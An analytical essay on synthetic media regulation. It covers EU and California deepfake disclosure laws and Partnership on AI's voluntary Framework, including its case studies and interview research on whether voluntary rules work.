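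The EU now imposes such a duty. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, and deployers, roughly its professional users, must disclose deepfakes. The EU definition of a deepfake covers realistic fake places and events as well as people. Deployers had no grace period, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that fail to add them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). By 18 November, 266 organizations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, and the Commission lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

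Disclosure does not address every harm. People who make sexual deepfakes often label them as fake, as Goodman and colleagues point out, but the label does not help the victim. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Goodman and colleagues contrast the election laws of two American states. Within 90 days of an election, Arizona requires disclosure on recordings of a person that someone has created or "intentionally manipulated" with digital technology. Read literally, that could include the minister's noise reduction. Indiana lets candidates sue only over altered recordings that are materially inaccurate and that a reasonable person would not recognize as altered. This is closer to the test Leibowicz wants. It is still uncertain how far the First Amendment allows states to require such labels.

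California's broader law took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that large AI providers must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detector. Only state authorities can enforce the law. The largest remaining gap is in platforms' feeds, because the EU guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks that AI companies add. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires large platforms to check for provenance data from 1 January 2027. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation.

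## What does PAI's framework ask of companies, and can voluntary rules work?

When disclosure laws took effect in the EU and California in August 2026, Partnership on AI (PAI) had been asking companies to do much the same voluntarily for more than three years. It published its Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media, known as the Framework, on 27 February 2023, after a year of drafting with more than 50 organizations. PAI had the final say on the wording and deliberately limited policymakers' role. On the Framework's website, PAI tells readers to think of it as "like a constitution, not a set of laws". The comparison overstates the Framework's force, because courts can enforce a constitution, whereas PAI neither audits nor certifies the organizations that sign up.

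PAI divides responsibility among three groups. Builders make the tools and include AI companies, open-source developers and app stores. Creators use those tools to make content, and range from large production companies to hobbyists. Distributors are either publishers, which choose what they run, or platforms, which mostly host what others post. The table lists each group's main duties under *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (Partnership on AI, 2023).

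| Group | Consent | Disclosure | Harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | No specific duty | Give users ways to disclose, and make best efforts to embed signals that machines can read | Publish limits on how people may use the tool, and seek to enforce them |
| Creators | Explain how they got the subject's informed consent, except in reasonable art, satire or expression | Disclose synthetic elements, especially if not knowing about them would change how people see the content | Explain their own approach to ethical use |
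| Publishers | Make sure the people shown agreed to distribution as well as creation | Disclose synthetic content they confidently detect, and clearly label harmful fakes they report on | Correct mistakes promptly |
| Platforms | No specific duty | Disclose synthetic content they confidently detect | Look for harmful content, then label, downrank or remove it |

Under PAI's framework, a platform has to disclose only the synthetic media it confidently detects, so a platform that checks less carefully has less to disclose. PAI also wants Builders to make synthetic media as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism", but does not say which aim takes priority when they conflict.

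PAI's consent rules don't require satirists to explain how they got consent, but the rule for publishers has no exception for satire. Read literally, that rule would bar a magazine from running a satirical deepfake of a president unless the president agreed. PAI presumably did not intend this, since it later treated satire of politicians as legitimate without their consent.

The Framework lists sexual deepfakes made without consent as one of fourteen harms. PAI notes that they can hurt the person shown even when they don't look real, but it wrote no separate rule for them. The general duties apply, so Builders should prohibit such uses and platforms should act on what they find. The EU's ban of 2 December goes further and also covers companies that never signed the Framework.

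### Eighteen supporters and their case studies

Ten organizations joined at launch, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe, the BBC and WITNESS. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others later brought the number to 18. Each organization's only firm obligation was to publish a case study of how it had applied the Framework to a real problem.

In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) analyze the first eleven case studies, one of which PAI wrote. They accept that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation. They say PAI could not force anyone to follow its guidance but could insist on a written account that outsiders could use to hold a company to its commitments.

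The obligation was looser in practice than in writing. The 2023 text calls for a case every year, but PAI's list has one from each supporter. Companies also chose their own subjects. Some described specific hard decisions, while others only acknowledged that creativity and safety can conflict.

The most useful pair of cases came from two public broadcasters that faced nearly the same problem and made opposite decisions. In 2022 the BBC commissioned a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members traditionally stay anonymous outside meetings. Blurring so many faces would have hidden the members' emotions, and the program team worried that it might make them look like perpetrators. The producers gave them synthetic faces instead, with each person's consent. According to Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the narrator explained the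 technique at the start, and a caption reading "Faces have been digitally altered" appeared whenever an interviewee was on screen.

CBC News wanted to interview a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to an online romance fraud and had not told his family. Software could have given him another face and voice while keeping his expressions and tone, but CBC's standards office refused to allow this. In Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), the broadcaster explains that it did not know enough about how the software company would use the footage, or whether the invented face might resemble a real person. It also thought viewers would judge the man's personality from the false face even if it was labeled. CBC later ruled out AI voices and likenesses for all confidential sources.

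The two broadcasters disagreed about whether disclosure would stop viewers from being misled. The BBC had not studied how its audience understood the captions, and CBC said it had no data on the risk. Both decisions fit the Framework, which Leibowicz seems to regard as a strength. In Partnership on AI's *PAI celebrates 1 year anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, she said the differences between cases highlighted "the importance of flexibility within policy frameworks". But neither case shows that the Framework changed a decision. The BBC's film aired in December 2022, before PAI published the Framework, and CBC relied on its own journalistic standards, which it found stricter than the Framework.

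### Consent from the dead and from politicians

D-ID, an AI video company, worked on an Israeli campaign in which dead victims of domestic violence appeared to tell their own stories. The campaign featured five victims, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's victims of domestic violence tell their stories in new AI project*. D-ID asked the victims' immediate families for consent, and the families helped write the scripts. Leibowicz and Cardona conclude that Creators still have to seek consent when the subject cannot give it.

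Relatives may be wrong about what the dead person would have wanted. In cases of domestic violence, a rule that named only the next of kin could give the decision to the killer. PAI later advised Creators to consult next of kin, estates or advocacy organizations, which leaves a way around that problem.

A strict consent rule would end deepfake satire of politicians. PAI's case study *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information* (2024) covers the New Hampshire robocall that imitated Biden. The political strategist who commissioned it said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden had not consented, but PAI says the use of a public figure's likeness does not necessarily require consent, and it objects to the robocall because of the harm.

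Leibowicz and Cardona compare the call with an imagined satirist's deepfake, in which Biden gives an Oval Office speech that makes fun of his gaffes and touches on how to vote. The video could be a joke, or someone could use the joke as cover for misleading voters. They advise Creators to consider how powerful the subject is, whether he is a public figure, and what harm the work might do. Biden's power and status are the same in both examples, so the judgment depends on the harm, which depends partly on whether viewers get the joke. A Builder can avoid the question by blocking images of public figures, as OpenAI did in its image generator, but this also blocks satirists.

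This difficulty helps explain why Leibowicz and Cardona want even creative work to carry disclosure. An artist can mislead people without meaning to, and WITNESS's *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) notes that no clear line separates real satire from malicious content. Disclosure avoids the need to decide what the maker intended.

Respeecher, a voice-cloning company that often works for the entertainment industry, objected that openly labeling a character's voice as synthetic could disrupt the audience's immersion. Leibowicz and Cardona answer that disclosure can be part of the work. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* placed halos above people whose faces the filmmakers had altered to protect them. That suits a documentary, whose viewers expect to see real people. It is a weaker answer for a fictional character, because the audience already knows the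 character is invented, and the credits could explain how the filmmakers made the voice. A clip posted online would lack the credits, though a signal embedded in the sound might survive.

A Creator who wants to disclose can still do it badly. In February 2024 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, released a speech in a synthetic version of his voice. The video had a label disclosing this, but the label was in English while the speech was in Urdu, and anyone who only listened would have missed it. PAI suggested that the Framework could call for labels in the language of the content and for spoken disclosure of synthetic audio.

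### Child safety and the 2025 recommendations

Eight more supporters have since contributed cases, many about direct disclosure. Code for Africa wrote about a manipulated video in South Africa's elections, and Truepic about authenticating pictures of cultural heritage in conflict zones. Two other cases concern child sexual abuse material. Researchers at Stanford concluded that direct disclosure has limited impact on this material, while the child safety nonprofit Thorn addressed how to reduce the risk that generative models will produce it. Prevention matters more here, since a label comes only after someone has made the image.

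Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) draws on the cases from all 18 supporters. It advises Builders to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, and companies to have dedicated teams for this material, for elections, and for other known harms such as gender-based violence. This advice is much more specific than the 2023 list of harms. PAI also recommends seeking consent even when someone's picture is already public, and it asks the industry to agree on which edits are important enough to disclose. For high-stakes uses, it says companies should consider third-party verification, a role PAI itself had declined.

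The Framework has changed less than PAI intended. PAI planned to revise it every year, and Leibowicz and Cardona listed additions prompted by the first cases, such as guidance on consent for dead or missing people. The version on PAI's website, which already lists the later cases, has the same twenty practices as the 2023 text.

### What the rule-makers think

For her doctoral research, Leibowicz held hour-long interviews with 23 people involved in governing synthetic media, asking what they thought of the problem and of the efforts to address it. Thirteen came from companies, newsrooms and civil society groups that had taken part in the Framework or the earlier detection contest. The other ten were policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe. She reports on the interviews in *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) and published the final version in the journal *Policy & Internet*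 (Leibowicz, 2026).

Ten interviewees thought synthetic media did more harm than good, and five thought the reverse. The 2025 preprint gives the second figure as "four", but its breakdown by sector lists five, which fits the total of 23 interviewees. The remaining eight said the question was too complicated or not worth asking. Several of those who saw more harm said their jobs had led them to focus on it. Some also pointed out that harmful uses arrive sooner, because a fake can deceive people without being perfect, while a medical chatbot, for example, has to be reliable before it does much good.

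Those who defended voluntary rules mostly valued them as preparation for law. An organization like PAI can move faster than a legislature and try out a rule before it becomes compulsory. One participant called such guidelines "an important first step to get convergence". The main complaint was that nothing happens to a company that ignores them. One policymaker joked that companies send Valentine's cards to NIST, the US standards agency, because its standards are voluntary. An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind". This criticism is more persuasive because it came from someone in the industry, who was speaking to the person who had led PAI's effort.

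Interviewees from every sector stressed corporate incentives. A policymaker said companies have two motivations, "making money and not breaking the law". A media participant said that whoever controls a screen guards every inch of it, which makes it hard to agree on a standard label. Leibowicz places much of her hope in people building trust early and over years, so that they can work on the problem without defending their employers' positions. Trust may well help them agree on a rule, but it does not make the rule cheaper to follow. She therefore wants voluntary guidance to feed into regulation that addresses those incentives. One civil society participant thought companies had already become less willing to take part, partly because of the threat of regulation.

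Interviews cannot show whether signing the Framework changed what a company did. Indicator's March 2026 audit of AI labels offers a rough check, because four of the five platforms it covered belong to Framework supporters. Pinterest, the only one that does not, did as well as Microsoft's LinkedIn and better than the other three. The comparison gives no sign that signing helped, though five platforms are too few to rule out an effect.

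Voluntary rules also can't do much about people who never sign them. Days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, someone released a fake recording in which the party leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss buying votes. It came out during a 48-hour ban on campaigning, which made it hard for his party to respond. PAI thinks the unknown maker probably used an open-source model. A disclosure law would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous forger, though it could bind the companies whose tools and platforms forgers use.

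### PAI's independence and her own

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from PAI in 2020. Leibowicz cites its resignation as an example of frustration with PAI's closeness to industry. One of her civil society interviewees said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought there was just enough distance between the two.

Leibowicz replies that most of PAI's partners are civil society organizations, that public benefit groups pay no dues, and that a growing share of its funding comes from philanthropy. She adds that this tension is typical of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society, media and others make rules together, and that it makes PAI more interesting to study. But the number of partners of each kind does not show how much influence each has, because companies help fund PAI and also decide whether to adopt its recommendations.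 A tension that makes PAI more interesting to study also doesn't necessarily make its rules better.

Leibowicz has her own conflict of interest, because she led both of the projects she studied, works full time for PAI and knew several of the interviewees professionally. She discloses all of this, and says that she did the research in her own time, that PAI had no editorial oversight, and that people seemed more forthright with a fellow practitioner. Some of the quotations are blunt enough to support that last claim. She also included policymakers partly because they might be more critical of PAI. But the other thirteen interviewees came from organizations that had chosen to work with PAI, which she acknowledges probably made them favor its approach. An interview with someone from Access Now would have been a harder test of that approach.

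Leibowicz largely agrees with the critics about the lack of enforcement. She concludes that voluntary guidance has to come before regulation and inform it, and many of her interviewees said it could not replace regulation. Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection* says that policymakers from NIST to the EU have cited the Framework. The citations show that policymakers knew about the Framework, but not that it changed the rules they wrote.

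PAI is now using the Framework as the model for guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis, including those thinking about suicide. The work grew out of a two-day workshop in March 2026 with AI companies, clinicians, researchers, civil society groups and people with lived experience. PAI planned to release a first version in late 2026, invite public comments and finish in 2027. It can reuse the Framework's drafting process, but probably less of its content, since telling people in crisis that they are talking to an AI would not help them much. Outsiders will also find it harder to check whether companies follow the guidance, because these conversations are private, whereas anyone can see whether a public post has a label.
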